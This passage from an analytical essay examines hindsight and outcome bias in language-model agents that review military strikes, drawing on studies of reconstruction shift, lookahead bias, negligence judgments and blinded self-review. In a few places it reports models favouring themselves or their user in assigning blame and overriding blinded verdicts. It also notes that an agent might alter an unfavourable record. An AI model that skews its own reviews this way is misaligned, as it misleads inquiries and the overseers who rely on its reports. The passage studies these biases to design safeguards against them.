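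A model can also err in the other direction, by overcorrecting for what it now knows. An agent that estimated a 30 per cent chance of civilians might try so hard to disregard the deaths that it reconstructs 15 per cent, a shift of −15 points. This halves the risk that the attacker seems to have accepted, so a reviewer might clear a commander who ignored a serious warning. After a strike that hurt nobody, overcorrection works against the attacker, because the agent underestimates how likely the harmless result had seemed and makes the strike look more dangerous than anyone thought at the time. The target is therefore a shift of zero, since an error in either direction can mislead a reviewer.

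The average shift can be zero even when an agent recovers none of its original estimates, for example if it reconstructs one 20 points too high and another 20 points too low. A shift of the same size also matters more when the original estimate was low. Three extra points hardly change an estimate of 50 per cent, but they raise an estimate of 2 per cent to 5 per cent. For a bunker that might hold 400 people, that increases the expected number of deaths from 8 to 20.

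### When the prompt states the outcome

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) measured this shift directly, using 90 short situations, each with two possible results, from a dataset described in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026). In one example from that dataset, a drought hits a region, and the possible results are that the crops perish or the water becomes contaminated.

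Jhang asked for the probability of each result under four conditions:

- The model read only the situation and gave a forecast.
- The model learned that the result had occurred, and Jhang told it to set this aside and reconstruct a prediction from the situation alone.
- The model learned that the result had occurred and got the same question about its prediction, but no instruction to set the result aside.
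- The model learned that the result had occurred and then got the original forecasting question again. Since the result had happened, the correct answer was 100 per cent.

Every question went to a separate session, so the model could not look up its earlier answer. An agent whose context has closed cannot look up its earlier answers either.

The table gives the average results for six model configurations. Each shift without the instruction is the shift with it plus Jhang's estimate of the effect of removing it.

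| Model | Shift when told to set the outcome aside | Shift without that instruction | Answer to the original question after learning the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 points | +46.0 points | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | +0.8 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning setting | −1.9 | +9.0 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning setting | −4.0 | −3.1 | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | +49.6 | 93% |
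| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | +46.4 | 94% |

Jhang's planned test found no hindsight bias in the first four configurations. When told to set the outcome aside, all four shifted slightly away from it. After correction for multiple tests, the upper bounds on their average shifts were −1.2 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, −1.8 for Sonnet 5.5, −0.3 for Flash at its low setting and −2.4 for Flash at its high setting. These bounds are only descriptive, because the planned test looked for a shift in the other direction. For Flash at its low setting, an ordinary 95 per cent interval just includes zero. All four average shifts are smaller than 5 points, which Jhang had chosen in advance as the smallest shift that would matter.

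The students in Fischhoff's second experiment got a similar instruction and stayed biased towards the outcome, so these models did better in one respect. But they needed the instruction. Removing it moved Sonnet 5.5 by 3.93 points towards the outcome and Flash at its high setting by 0.85. Jhang had registered this comparison as a formal test only for those two configurations. The unregistered differences were 11 points for Flash at its low setting and about 50 for GPT-6.1 Sol, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B.

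GPT-6.1 Sol's jump of 50 points is probably too large to be a subtle distortion of judgment. When Jhang simply repeated the forecasting question after revealing the result, the model answered 100 per cent every time. It may have treated the question about its prediction similarly, reporting what had happened instead of what it would have expected. Sonnet 5.5 and Flash at its high setting gave only about 75 per cent even after learning that the result had occurred, as if they were still judging the situation alone, and removing the instruction to leave out the result changed their answers little. Flash at its low setting doesn't fit this pattern well, since it gave 94 per cent but shifted by only 9 points. Whatever the explanation, a reviewer who asks an agent "How likely did this seem?" without that instruction could get an answer that is wrong by 50 points.

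Jhang names several possible causes of the small negative shifts and does not choose between them. The situations are public, so the models may have seen them in training. The wording of the reconstruction question may lower the answers. The original forecasts are also noisy. When Jhang repeated 96 of the experiment's single-answer calls, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same number 70 times and Sonnet 5.5 45 times. A difference of a few points on one question may therefore be noise, even if the average over 90 questions is meaningful.

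The shift also depended on the answer format. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the average shift went from −4.0 to +0.5 for Flash at its high setting, and from almost zero to +6.2 for gpt-oss-120b. A military could not measure a model's shift once and subtract it from every later reconstruction, because a different prompt may produce a different error.

### When the model learned the outcome in training

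Language models also know about many events from their training, and telling them to ignore that knowledge works much less well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 were settled before any of the models finished training, so the answers were probably in the training data. The rest were settled after all the models finished training, so the answers could not have been in the data. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, when none of the questions had been settled.

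Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. If the models could ignore what they had learned, they would do equally well on both sets of questions. Without the instruction, they did much better on the questions whose answers they had probably seen. The instruction removed 48 per cent of that advantage.

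The later questions might have been harder. Li and colleagues checked this with questions settled in the last three months of 2024, before DeepSeek-V3.2's training ended but after GPT-5.1's did. DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204. On questions that neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better, so DeepSeek's advantage on the 2024 questions probably came from knowing the answers.

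Asking the models to reason step by step did not solve the problem. Three of the nine were reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. About 99 per cent of their reasoning traces did not mention anything after the cutoff date, yet they kept a larger advantage than the other models. So even if an agent's reasoning never mentions the outcome, a reviewer cannot conclude that the agent ignored it.

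All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such an instruction better. The study also measured accuracy on two different sets of questions, so it does not show how many points any single forecast moved. But its result points in the opposite direction from Jhang's, because the forecasts stayed closer to what happened than they could have if the models had not known the outcomes.

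The likely reason is where the knowledge is stored. An instruction can single out an outcome stated in the prompt, and a reviewer can delete it. An outcome learned in training is mixed in with everything else the model learned, in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine all its answers. The model may lean towards the right answer without recalling any particular report that it could set aside. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives the example of a model that was given the news of a government loan to Kodak in July 2020 and stated complete confidence that this was good for the share price. The shares rose 318 per cent the next day and the surge was widely reported, so the answer alone does not show whether the model reasoned well or remembered the surge.

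This affects any test that uses a famous strike. Accounts of the Al Firdos bombing have been public for 35 years, so a current model playing a 1991 planner was almost certainly trained on reports of the families inside. Telling it to forget those reports will probably not limit it to what the planners knew. Widely reported events may be especially hard to suppress. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the instruction removed 91 per cent of the advantage on business questions but only 33 per cent on questions about politics and geopolitics.

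An agent that reviews last week's strike has usually learned the result from its prompt. But if its operators later train it on reports of past strikes, those results become part of the model. A military that wants an agent to reconstruct its own earlier estimates should therefore keep a copy of the version that made them.

### When the case file contains hindsight

Even an agent that ignores the stated outcome may infer it from the rest of the file. A patient's medical record, like the file on a strike, contains dated entries from before and after the result. *Hindsight Bias in Clinical Temporal Reasoning* (2026), by Matsuura, Kumar and colleagues, examines how later data affect a model's judgments about such records. According to Jhang, they found that judgments in comparisons of clinical timelines shifted with the outcome in a way consistent with hindsight. This need not contradict Jhang's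 own finding, since his results depended heavily on the instruction and the model.

In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) looked for hindsight in the test material. Researchers often test diagnostic agents on cases adapted from hospital discharge summaries, which doctors write once they know the diagnosis. When an agent orders a test that the patient never had, a simulator generates the result, often with access to the final diagnosis. Benchmark developers worry that the simulator will reveal the diagnosis, and they remove case descriptions that name the disease.

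Zhu and colleagues studied 27,489 emergency admissions and found that giving the simulator the diagnosis barely changed the laboratory results it invented. The case descriptions had a much larger effect. The researchers gave four language models different descriptions of the same 1,053 patients and asked them to choose a diagnosis from 50 categories. The models were right 25.4 per cent of the time when given the information recorded on arrival and the patient's earlier medical history, 39.7 per cent when given summaries of the kind used in benchmarks, and 45.3 per cent when given the history in the discharge notes.

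Deleting disease names from every version did not narrow the gap. The descriptions still contained clues in ordinary clinical terms, such as "melena" (black stools), which suggests bleeding in the gut. A doctor who knows the diagnosis is likely to record the symptoms that fit it. The gap also persisted when the researchers rewrote the arrival records in the same narrative style as the summaries, so writing style does not explain it.

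Hindsight may not explain the whole gap. The database has no notes from the doctors who first questioned the patients, and those doctors may well have heard about some of these symptoms when the patients arrived. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

An investigator's summary of a strike could also reveal the outcome through its choice of details. Suppose surveillance images show a courtyard with two trucks, a generator, some crates and a washing line. An officer writing before the strike might mention the trucks and the generator, while one writing after a family has died there will probably mention the washing line. Both descriptions are true and neither says that anyone died, but the second makes it easier for an agent to "predict" that civilians would be there. Removing every mention of the deaths would not fix this. The agent needs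 the original images and reports, or a description written before the strike.

### When the original estimate was logged

An agent reviewing a recent strike is in much the same position as the models in Jhang's experiment. It has learned the outcome from its prompt, its original session has closed, and it has to work out what it would have thought. On that evidence, a current model given a clear instruction may come within a few points of its earlier estimate on average. Li and colleagues' result is a better guide if the agent's developers have since trained it on the outcome, and Zhu and colleagues' result applies if the agent works from a file that someone prepared afterwards.

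The comparison with Jhang's experiment has limits. The situations were one sentence long, and the dataset's designers chose results that were all at least slightly plausible. A targeting agent may have read hundreds of reports before estimating a probability of 2 per cent. The average shift of −3 points for ordinary events would put that estimate below zero, so it can't apply here, and nobody has measured the shift for rare disasters. Jhang's models also did not help cause the events they judged. It is unknown whether an agent would reconstruct its estimate differently if the answer affected whether its own strike looked reckless.

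A logged estimate removes most of this difficulty. If the decision record shows 2 per cent and the agent now reconstructs its estimate as 20 per cent, the reviewer should use the logged figure, provided the log is intact and the agent answered the right question at the time.

A military could also use the log to measure the agent's own reconstruction shift, by asking the agent to reconstruct its estimates for several hundred past strikes and comparing the answers with the logged ones. It should analyse the deadly strikes and the harmless ones separately. If the agent raised its estimates of the chance of civilian deaths after deadly strikes and lowered them after harmless ones, the errors could cancel out in an average over both groups. The agent must not see the logged figures before it answers, because it may repeat its logged 2 per cent without reconstructing anything. In another of Jhang's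 experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 estimated factual quantities after seeing a number attributed to a reliable source. Raising that number raised their estimates by a little under half as much, in proportional terms.

A log cannot contain an estimate the agent never made. The reasonable-commander test also covers checks the attacker skipped. If the agent never considered asking for a morning photograph, it will have recorded no opinion on whether one was worth requesting. It has to form that opinion during the review, when it may already have the photograph.

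*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) shows how misleading hindsight can be. Ling gave GPT-5.5 medical cases that it could diagnose correctly when it had all the evidence. In the main experiment, with 181 cases, the model started with little information and chose what to ask for. After three requests, it reached the right diagnosis 33.1 per cent of the time. Ling then let it read the completed case, without the diagnosis, and pick out the most useful facts. A fresh session that saw only the top three facts was right 73.5 per cent of the time.

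Part of the difference arose because some requests produced nothing new. But when Ling compared equal numbers of facts, the facts chosen afterwards still led to the right diagnosis 63.0 per cent of the time. In almost two-thirds of cases, the model failed to find the fact it later ranked first within six requests. Giving it a menu of possible questions, with the answers hidden, did not improve its choices.

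The model had an unfair advantage the second time because it could see what each question would have revealed. An agent reviewing a strike has the same advantage once the file contains the photograph of families leaving the bunker. It will easily identify the photograph as the decisive check and may conclude that it should obviously have asked for it. To judge fairly whether the check looked worthwhile before anyone knew what it would show, the agent needs the record of possible checks without their results.

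## Whether language models fault decisions that turned out badly

An agent that can see its original estimate can still judge a strike by its result. Suppose the agent logged a 5 per cent chance that a family was in a farmhouse. The law sets no threshold, so the agent has to decide whether that risk was acceptable. Without contradicting the estimate, it may write that the risk was low if the strike was harmless, or that no careful commander would accept a one-in-twenty chance of killing a family if the strike was deadly. The result can also affect whether it describes an informant's report as the best intelligence available or as an uncorroborated tip.

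A model that accurately reconstructs its earlier forecasts may still judge its decisions unfairly. To test for this, researchers have to show it the same decision with different outcomes and see whether its judgment changes.

### Older models on negligence

*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated one of Kneer and Skoczeń's negligence experiments on GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, all now several generations old. Each model first estimated how likely a bad outcome was. With that estimate still in the conversation, it then read that the harm had or hadn't happened. It then answered six questions about how likely the harm had been, whether the person in the story had good reason to expect no harm, recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment.

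The researchers measured the outcome effect with Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two average answers by the typical spread of the answers. Among people, the largest of the six effects was 0.83. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, all six effects were significant and ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. Claude 2.1's effects were 5.77 for negligence, 4.47 for blame and 2.86 for punishment. Gemini Pro showed significant effects only on the two questions about likelihood (3.00 and 2.70), but just 28 of its 100 responses were usable.

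Part of this gap comes from how *d* is calculated. The models' answers varied only about half as much as people's, so the same shift in ratings produces nearly twice the *d*. Adjusting for this would raise the human figure only to about 1.5, far below Claude 2.1's scores. These models changed their judgments even with their own earlier estimates in view, so showing an agent a logged forecast may not stop it from doing the same.

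Almeida and colleagues also showed the models both versions of the story together. GPT-4 then rated the two decisions as about equally negligent, but still assigned much more blame and punishment when the harm had happened. For Claude 2.1, the outcome's effect on negligence ratings fell to 1.73, while its effect on blame rose to 6.37. Most of the effects grew for Llama 2. Side-by-side comparison helps people considerably but did not reliably help these models.

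Another experiment in the paper tested judgments of intention, which can separate a war crime from a careless breach. Participants read about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme after hearing that it will also affect the environment, which he doesn't care about. When the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent of people said he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23 per cent said he had helped it intentionally. The difference was larger for GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro, at 100 per cent and zero. A model with the same tendency might treat civilian deaths that a commander foresaw as deaths he intended.

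Fine-tuning, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text, may be partly responsible. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in 2025, compared versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma on 80 such stories. The versions that had not been fine-tuned showed little of the asymmetry, and fine-tuning increased it in all three models.

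More recently, *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) suggests that the outcome still matters a great deal when language models grade the work of other agents. In both judges for which the researchers made the comparison, revealing the outcome changed the grades more than the evidence about how the agent had worked did. Some of that change may be justified, since success is some evidence of good work. The judges were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the leading models may behave differently.

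### Lessons written after bad luck

Many agents write notes after a task and read them before the next one. If a note treats a chance failure as a mistake, the agent may give up a sound method for a worse one. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 11 current models and a preregistered analysis.

The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices. Each task had two interchangeable tools that cost the same. In a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs, the better tool succeeded 80 to 93 per cent of the time and the worse one 50 to 70 per cent. In a scripted earlier run, an agent used one of the tools, and Nakayashiki set the outcome to either a success or a temporary failure. The logs were long enough that one more result could not change which tool had the higher success rate.

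A model read the earlier run and wrote a lesson from it, using the instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system for agents. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the earlier result and one stored note, and chose which tool to call first in the next run.

When the better tool had failed by chance, sessions that read the lesson drawn from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time. The rate was 0.4 per cent for sessions that read an irrelevant note or a lesson from a successful run. The lesson had this effect only when sessions also learned of the failure. Sessions that read the same lesson but learned that the earlier run had succeeded chose the worse tool 0.2 per cent of the time.

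The average hides large differences between models. The table gives the percentage of sessions in which the model chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance. The last two columns show the results when Nakayashiki changed the instructions for writing the lesson.

| Model | Standard lesson | Irrelevant note | Lesson judging only prior information | Lesson from one neutral instruction |
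|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1 | 4.3 | 33.1 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 0 | 16.0 | 3.1 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9 | 0 | 18.4 | 15.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 0 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
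| **Average of all 11** | **11.6** | **0.4** | **7.5** | **3.1** |

In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure was "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the better tool. In another task, Qwen 3.8 Max advised switching tools if the first one failed during a run. In the next session, the model misapplied this advice by starting with the worse tool before anything had failed in the new run.

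The harm from such a mistake depends on how often an agent makes it. If the better tool fails 15 per cent of the time and the worse one 40 per cent, an agent that chose the worse tool as often as the average model would fail about 18 per cent of the time. One that chose it as often as Qwen 3.8 Max would fail about 25 per cent of the time. If the tools were two ways of checking for civilians, an agent that switched to the worse one after a careful but unlucky strike could make its later strikes more dangerous.

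Switching after a failure can be rational, because the failure might mean that the tool has broken. In half of the tasks, the log included a note that failures were independent and one-off. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points in those tasks, compared with 18 in the others. Only the smaller effect is clearly an error. A reviewer of a strike faces the same uncertainty when an informant was wrong, because the informant may have made an honest mistake or started working for the enemy. The agent's notes should therefore include whatever investigators know about why the information was wrong.

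Lucky successes had almost no effect on later choices. After the worse tool happened to succeed, sessions chose it again 0.4 per cent of the time with the lesson and 0.3 per cent with an irrelevant note. DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to an exception, choosing the worse tool in 8 of 256 tasks with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant note. These results are only mildly reassuring about careless strikes that hurt nobody, because the sessions could see from hundreds of runs that the tool was worse, and a military rarely has such a record for a skipped check. The scripted agent also gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one, which may have made the bad decision easier to recognise.

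One of the changed instructions closely resembles the Rendulic rule. It told the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, and to recommend something different only if it wasn't. This lowered the average rate of bad choices from 11.6 to 7.5 per cent. It eliminated the problem for Gemini 3.8 Flash but had no measurable effect on Mistral Large 4. Telling an agent to apply the legal standard may therefore be ineffective, depending on the model.

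The other change reduced the average further, to 3.1 per cent. ReasoningBank normally gives the model one instruction after a success and another after a failure, which tells it to work out why the run failed. Nakayashiki replaced both with a neutral instruction that let the model write that nothing needed to change. A military that asks "What went wrong?" only after civilians die may similarly push its agents to find a fault, so it should use the same form after every strike. It would also need to check that agents using this form still learn about real problems, because none of the failures in the experiment were signs that a tool had become less reliable.

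The study measured which tool a model chose next, without having the model judge whether the earlier decision had been reasonable. Qwen's misapplied advice shows that bad luck can carry over into a model's later choices without the model blaming anyone for it. The results are therefore direct evidence that chance can distort an agent's later choices, but only indirect evidence about how it judges earlier decisions. Three of the models never made the mistake, so the problem is not universal.

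### Judging its own failures

People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's on the person, which psychologists call actor-observer asymmetry. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, looked for it in language models. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 accounts of failed tasks with debatable causes. In one, an agent asked to "clean up" some code deleted parts that the other party may have wanted to keep. Half the accounts involved a human user and an agent, and half involved two agents.

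Each model judged every account twice, once in the role of the agent that had done the work and once as an outside reviewer. It had to decide whether the main cause was the agent's own error or something external, such as a vague request. In the 100 cases with two agents, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent 65 times as a reviewer and 45 times as the agent. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 62 and 39.

The results differed when the other party was a human. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in 99 cases as a reviewer and in 95 when judging the work as its own. GPT-5 still showed a large gap, blaming the agent in 94 cases as a reviewer and in 73 when judging the work as its own. Both models mostly sided with the user, even though the accounts were meant to leave the cause open. After a strike, such an agent might take the blame when an officer's order was vague but shift blame to another agent that supplied the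 target. Either error would mislead an inquiry, and an agent that readily accepts blame could hide the failure of the person who is legally responsible.

The models read someone else's transcript under a prompt that described it as their own, so an agent may judge decisions it actually made more or less harshly than the experiment suggests. A prompt that assigns the role of reviewer may also encourage a model to look for faults, so the gap between the roles does not necessarily mean that the models favoured themselves.

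Li and colleagues ran another test in which the true cause was known. An agent answered questions using documents from a search system. A failure was the search system's fault if a necessary document was missing, and the agent's fault if it had everything it needed but answered wrongly. A strike review must similarly distinguish information that was unavailable from information that someone misread. On financial questions, the open model QwQ-32B classified 54.9 per cent of the cases correctly, and its classification changed with its role in 18.1 per cent. The prompts told it to be defensive in one role and critical in the other, so some of the changes may be the result of following those instructions.

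The researchers trained a much smaller model to state the explanation its role suggested, test it against the evidence and then reach a single conclusion. The trained model classified 71.2 per cent of the cases correctly, and its answer depended on its role in 12.4 per cent. This suggests that training can reduce the asymmetry, although the model still got more than a quarter of the cases wrong.

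Every case in the study was a failure, so the study does not show how an agent's leniency towards itself would combine with a bias from knowing the outcome. The two biases might partly cancel out after a deadly strike but reinforce each other after a harmless one. Suppose an agent rates the carelessness of strikes from 0 to 10 and takes 2 points off for its own. It also adds 2 points if civilians died and takes off 2 if they didn't. A reasonable strike of its own that deserves a 3 would still get a 3 if civilians died, but a careless one that deserves a 7 would also get a 3 if nobody was hurt. A military that tested the agent only on deadly strikes would conclude that it was unbiased and miss its leniency towards careless strikes that happened to hurt nobody.

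How an agent describes its conduct may also affect another model's verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models put more blame on narrators who criticised themselves, and that narrators' attempts to justify themselves backfired. An admission can be evidence of fault, as the paper acknowledges. But two agents might make the same decision and describe it in different tones, which is another reason to look at the inputs and actions first.

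### Whether models should agree with people

A model might try to apply the reasonable-commander test by reproducing what people consider reasonable. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) tested whether models can do this. One experiment repeated a study by the legal scholar Christopher Jaeger, in which people read about four accidents and rated how negligent someone had been for not taking a precaution. The stories varied in how common the precaution was and whether it was worth its cost.

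People cared more about common practice. On a 21-point scale, they rated the omission 4.98 points more negligent when 90 per cent of others took the precaution than when 10 per cent did. Whether the precaution was worth its cost made a difference of only 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

Arbel gave the stories to seven models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each story went to a fresh session, so a model could not adjust one answer to match another. The models also played fictional people with specified ages, incomes and political views. On average, common practice moved their ratings by 9.71 points, and cost moved them by 4.41. All but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more weight to common practice than to cost, as people had. But the models exaggerated both effects, much as the older models had exaggerated the effect of a bad outcome.

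A model that imitated these ratings perfectly would still not be applying the legal test. If every planner in an air force skips an easy check, ordinary people may see little wrong with skipping it, but the law still requires feasible precautions. American negligence law has a similar principle. In a 1932 case that Arbel cites, Judge Learned Hand wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". An agent that judges care by common practice would approve careless habits that are widespread, which a review should catch.

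A model trained to match the judgments of juries or past military investigations could also learn people's outcome bias. If it exaggerated that bias, it would judge worse than the people it copied. Arbel's result doesn't show how the models would have rated the same omission if nothing had gone wrong, because every story in Jaeger's study ended in an accident.

Agreement with people is therefore a poor measure of fairness. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that reasoning models closely matched people's views on how responsible patients were for their illnesses, but this doesn't show that either the models or the people judged well. A high correlation can also hide a difference in how strongly the outcome affects judgments. In the experiment on negligence, GPT-4's average answers had a correlation of 0.84 with people's, even though the outcome affected its answers much more.

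Almeida and colleagues point out that reducing a model's exaggerated bias brings it closer to people until the two are equally biased, and then moves it away from them again. Developers who want a model to apply the Rendulic rule should accept that it will disagree with people. They could instead compare the model with experienced officers who have read the same file without learning the result, although officers disagree too much about proportionality for any single verdict to serve as the right answer.

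## Withholding the outcome from the judge and measuring its effect

A strike's result cannot bias officers who have never heard it. If a language model has already seen the result, its operators can restore that protection by opening a fresh session of the same model. This *blinded copy* reads the decision record without the outcome and gives its own verdict. The best evidence for this approach comes from decisions about loans, scholarships and quarrels between neighbours.

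### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each case came in eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, and a ninth that mentioned neither. The answer to the ninth shows what the model decides when it does not know the person's race or gender, which gave the researchers a baseline for the other eight.

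They measured answers in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no", so each extra logit multiplies the odds of a yes by about 2.7. If the blind answer has a 50 per cent chance of being yes, a shift of 1.34 logits towards yes raises that chance to 79 per cent, and a shift of 5.46 raises it to 99.6 per cent. The table gives the average distance from the blind answer, in either direction, when the model knew the person's race and gender.

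| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 logits | 3.85 logits |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a rewritten version that omits them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The question closest to the Rendulic rule, which asked what the model would have decided without knowing the details, did worst. Even a version of the case rewritten without those details did not help while the original was still in the conversation.

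The instructions reduced the models' favouritism towards particular groups on average, but didn't eliminate it. They also often made the models more likely to say yes to everyone, and sometimes reversed a bias. In one scholarship case, GPT-4.1 at first favoured men by 0.67 logits. When the researchers asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender, it favoured women by 1.95 logits. An agent reviewing strikes could similarly respond to "ignore the deaths" by approving almost everything. Its verdicts would then be useless, even though they no longer depended on the outcome.

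Both models are old, and they had to answer in one word without reasoning first. A large difference in logits can also leave a decision unchanged, since a model at 5 logits and a model at 10 will both almost certainly say yes. When Jhang told current models to set an outcome aside, their answers came within a few points of their blind forecasts on average, so newer models may follow such instructions much better. The case for blinding doesn't depend on how well models follow them, because a fact absent from both the session and the model's training can't affect the answer.

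Direct comparisons in people are rare. *Can knowledgeable experts assess costs and outcomes as if they were ignorant?* describes one with 14 clinicians, some of whom estimated what would have happened to patients without a genetic test whose results they had already seen. It found no significant difference between these clinicians and those who had not seen the results, but the sample was very small, and the paper still recommends real blinding.

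### Consulting the blinded copy

Christian and Mazor then gave each model a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of itself. The models did not use it reliably. GPT-4.1 called its copy in 24 per cent of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and in 35 per cent when asked what it would have decided without knowing them. Its messages never stated the person's race or gender outright, but gendered pronouns revealed gender in 33 per cent of them under the first prompt and 18 per cent under the second. For Qwen, the figures were 78 and 65 per cent. Sometimes a model sent the facts of the case without the question.

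The researchers therefore removed the details themselves and showed each model its copy's answer. The models mostly adopted that answer. Their final answers were closer to the blind ones than with any of the instructions alone, and no longer significantly favoured any group.

The models sometimes overrode their copies. In a second experiment with 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about cleaning, the user told the model which side they were on, while the copy saw only "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83 per cent of the time when the copy sided with the user and 76 per cent when it sided against the user. For Qwen, the figures were 94 and 89 per cent. The models therefore still favoured the user somewhat, though much less than they did without the copy.

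Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly biased. That may be too strong, because a model could also find a verdict against its user less convincing without recognising why. Either way, an agent that reviews its commander's strike might be most inclined to override the blind copy's verdict when it goes against the commander. That verdict therefore needs to go into a record that the agent cannot alter.

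### A procedure for reviewing strikes

These results suggest sealing the decision record before the outcome exists, removing anything that hints at the outcome, having a blinded copy of the agent classify the strike, and only then revealing what happened. No military is known to use this procedure.

The software should seal the record at the cut-off, the last moment when anyone could have stopped the attack, rather than when the commander gives the order. To seal it, the software stores a copy of the inputs, searches, estimates and actions, and sends a digital fingerprint of that copy to an office outside the unit. The fingerprint is a short code that no longer matches the file if anyone changes it.

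The timing of a written record matters even when its content is the same. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) had five Gemini models defend finished reports and calculations against a user's complaint. When the complaint was mistaken, the models spoiled correct work in 54.7 per cent of 75 trials. Listing their main claims, checks and confidence before reading the complaint reduced this to 12.0 per cent, while writing the same list afterwards reduced it only to 45.3 per cent. The models with an earlier list still repaired 23 of 25 flawed drafts, compared with 24 without one. A casualty report differs from a complaint, but it also arrives after the work and puts pressure on the agent to reinterpret it.

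Bui also found two weaknesses that matter for strikes. On long tasks the models often skipped writing the list, so a targeting system would have to refuse to continue until the estimates were written down. The models also sometimes recorded a mistaken complaint as fact in a later list. A strike record that stays open while the first reports come in could be contaminated in the same way.

A record sealed before the outcome is known can't reveal it, so any hints must come from what people add later. An investigator might name the file after a school, attach a summary that dwells on the washing line, or replace a database entry with the corrected one. Reviewers should work from the sealed originals wherever possible. They can also test for leaks by having another model guess the outcome, once from the originals and once from the file prepared for review. The model will probably beat chance on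 both, because dangerous strikes kill civilians more often. But if it does better on the prepared file, someone has added a clue.

The blinded copy then chooses among "lawful on this record", "possible violation" and "not enough information", and lists the facts and omitted checks its choice depends on. It should do this in several separate sessions. GPT-4.1's probabilities varied so much between identical requests that Christian and Mazor averaged the probabilities from 50 requests.

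The final step has a precedent in forensic science. *Context Management Toolbox* describes linear sequential unmasking, in which an examiner analyses a fingerprint from the crime scene and states how confident they are before seeing the suspect's print. After seeing it, they may change the analysis only within set limits. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* adds that they should document every change. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory moved towards such a sequence partly because it had mistakenly identified a man named Mayfield. The move followed an official inquiry, which found that circular reasoning had played a role in the error.

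In a strike review, a reviewer who has learned the outcome should be able to change the blind verdict only by citing a fact that the attacker had, or could have obtained, before the cut-off. Suppose the copy clears a strike on a courtyard logged as empty, and rescuers find eight bodies there. The reviewer rechecks the sealed video and sees people entering an hour before the launch. The reviewer can cite that footage to change the verdict, but can't change it by arguing that a 2 per cent risk was too high if the copy knew about that risk and accepted it.

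Such a rule could also protect a bad verdict. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that scores from an earlier evaluation shift a model's later scores, and that neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect in the case tested. A reviewer who reads "lawful" first may dismiss the video. One remedy is to give the outcome and the sealed record to someone who hasn't seen the blind verdict and have them list any earlier facts the outcome reveals. A second person can then compare that list with the verdict.

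### What a request for review gives away

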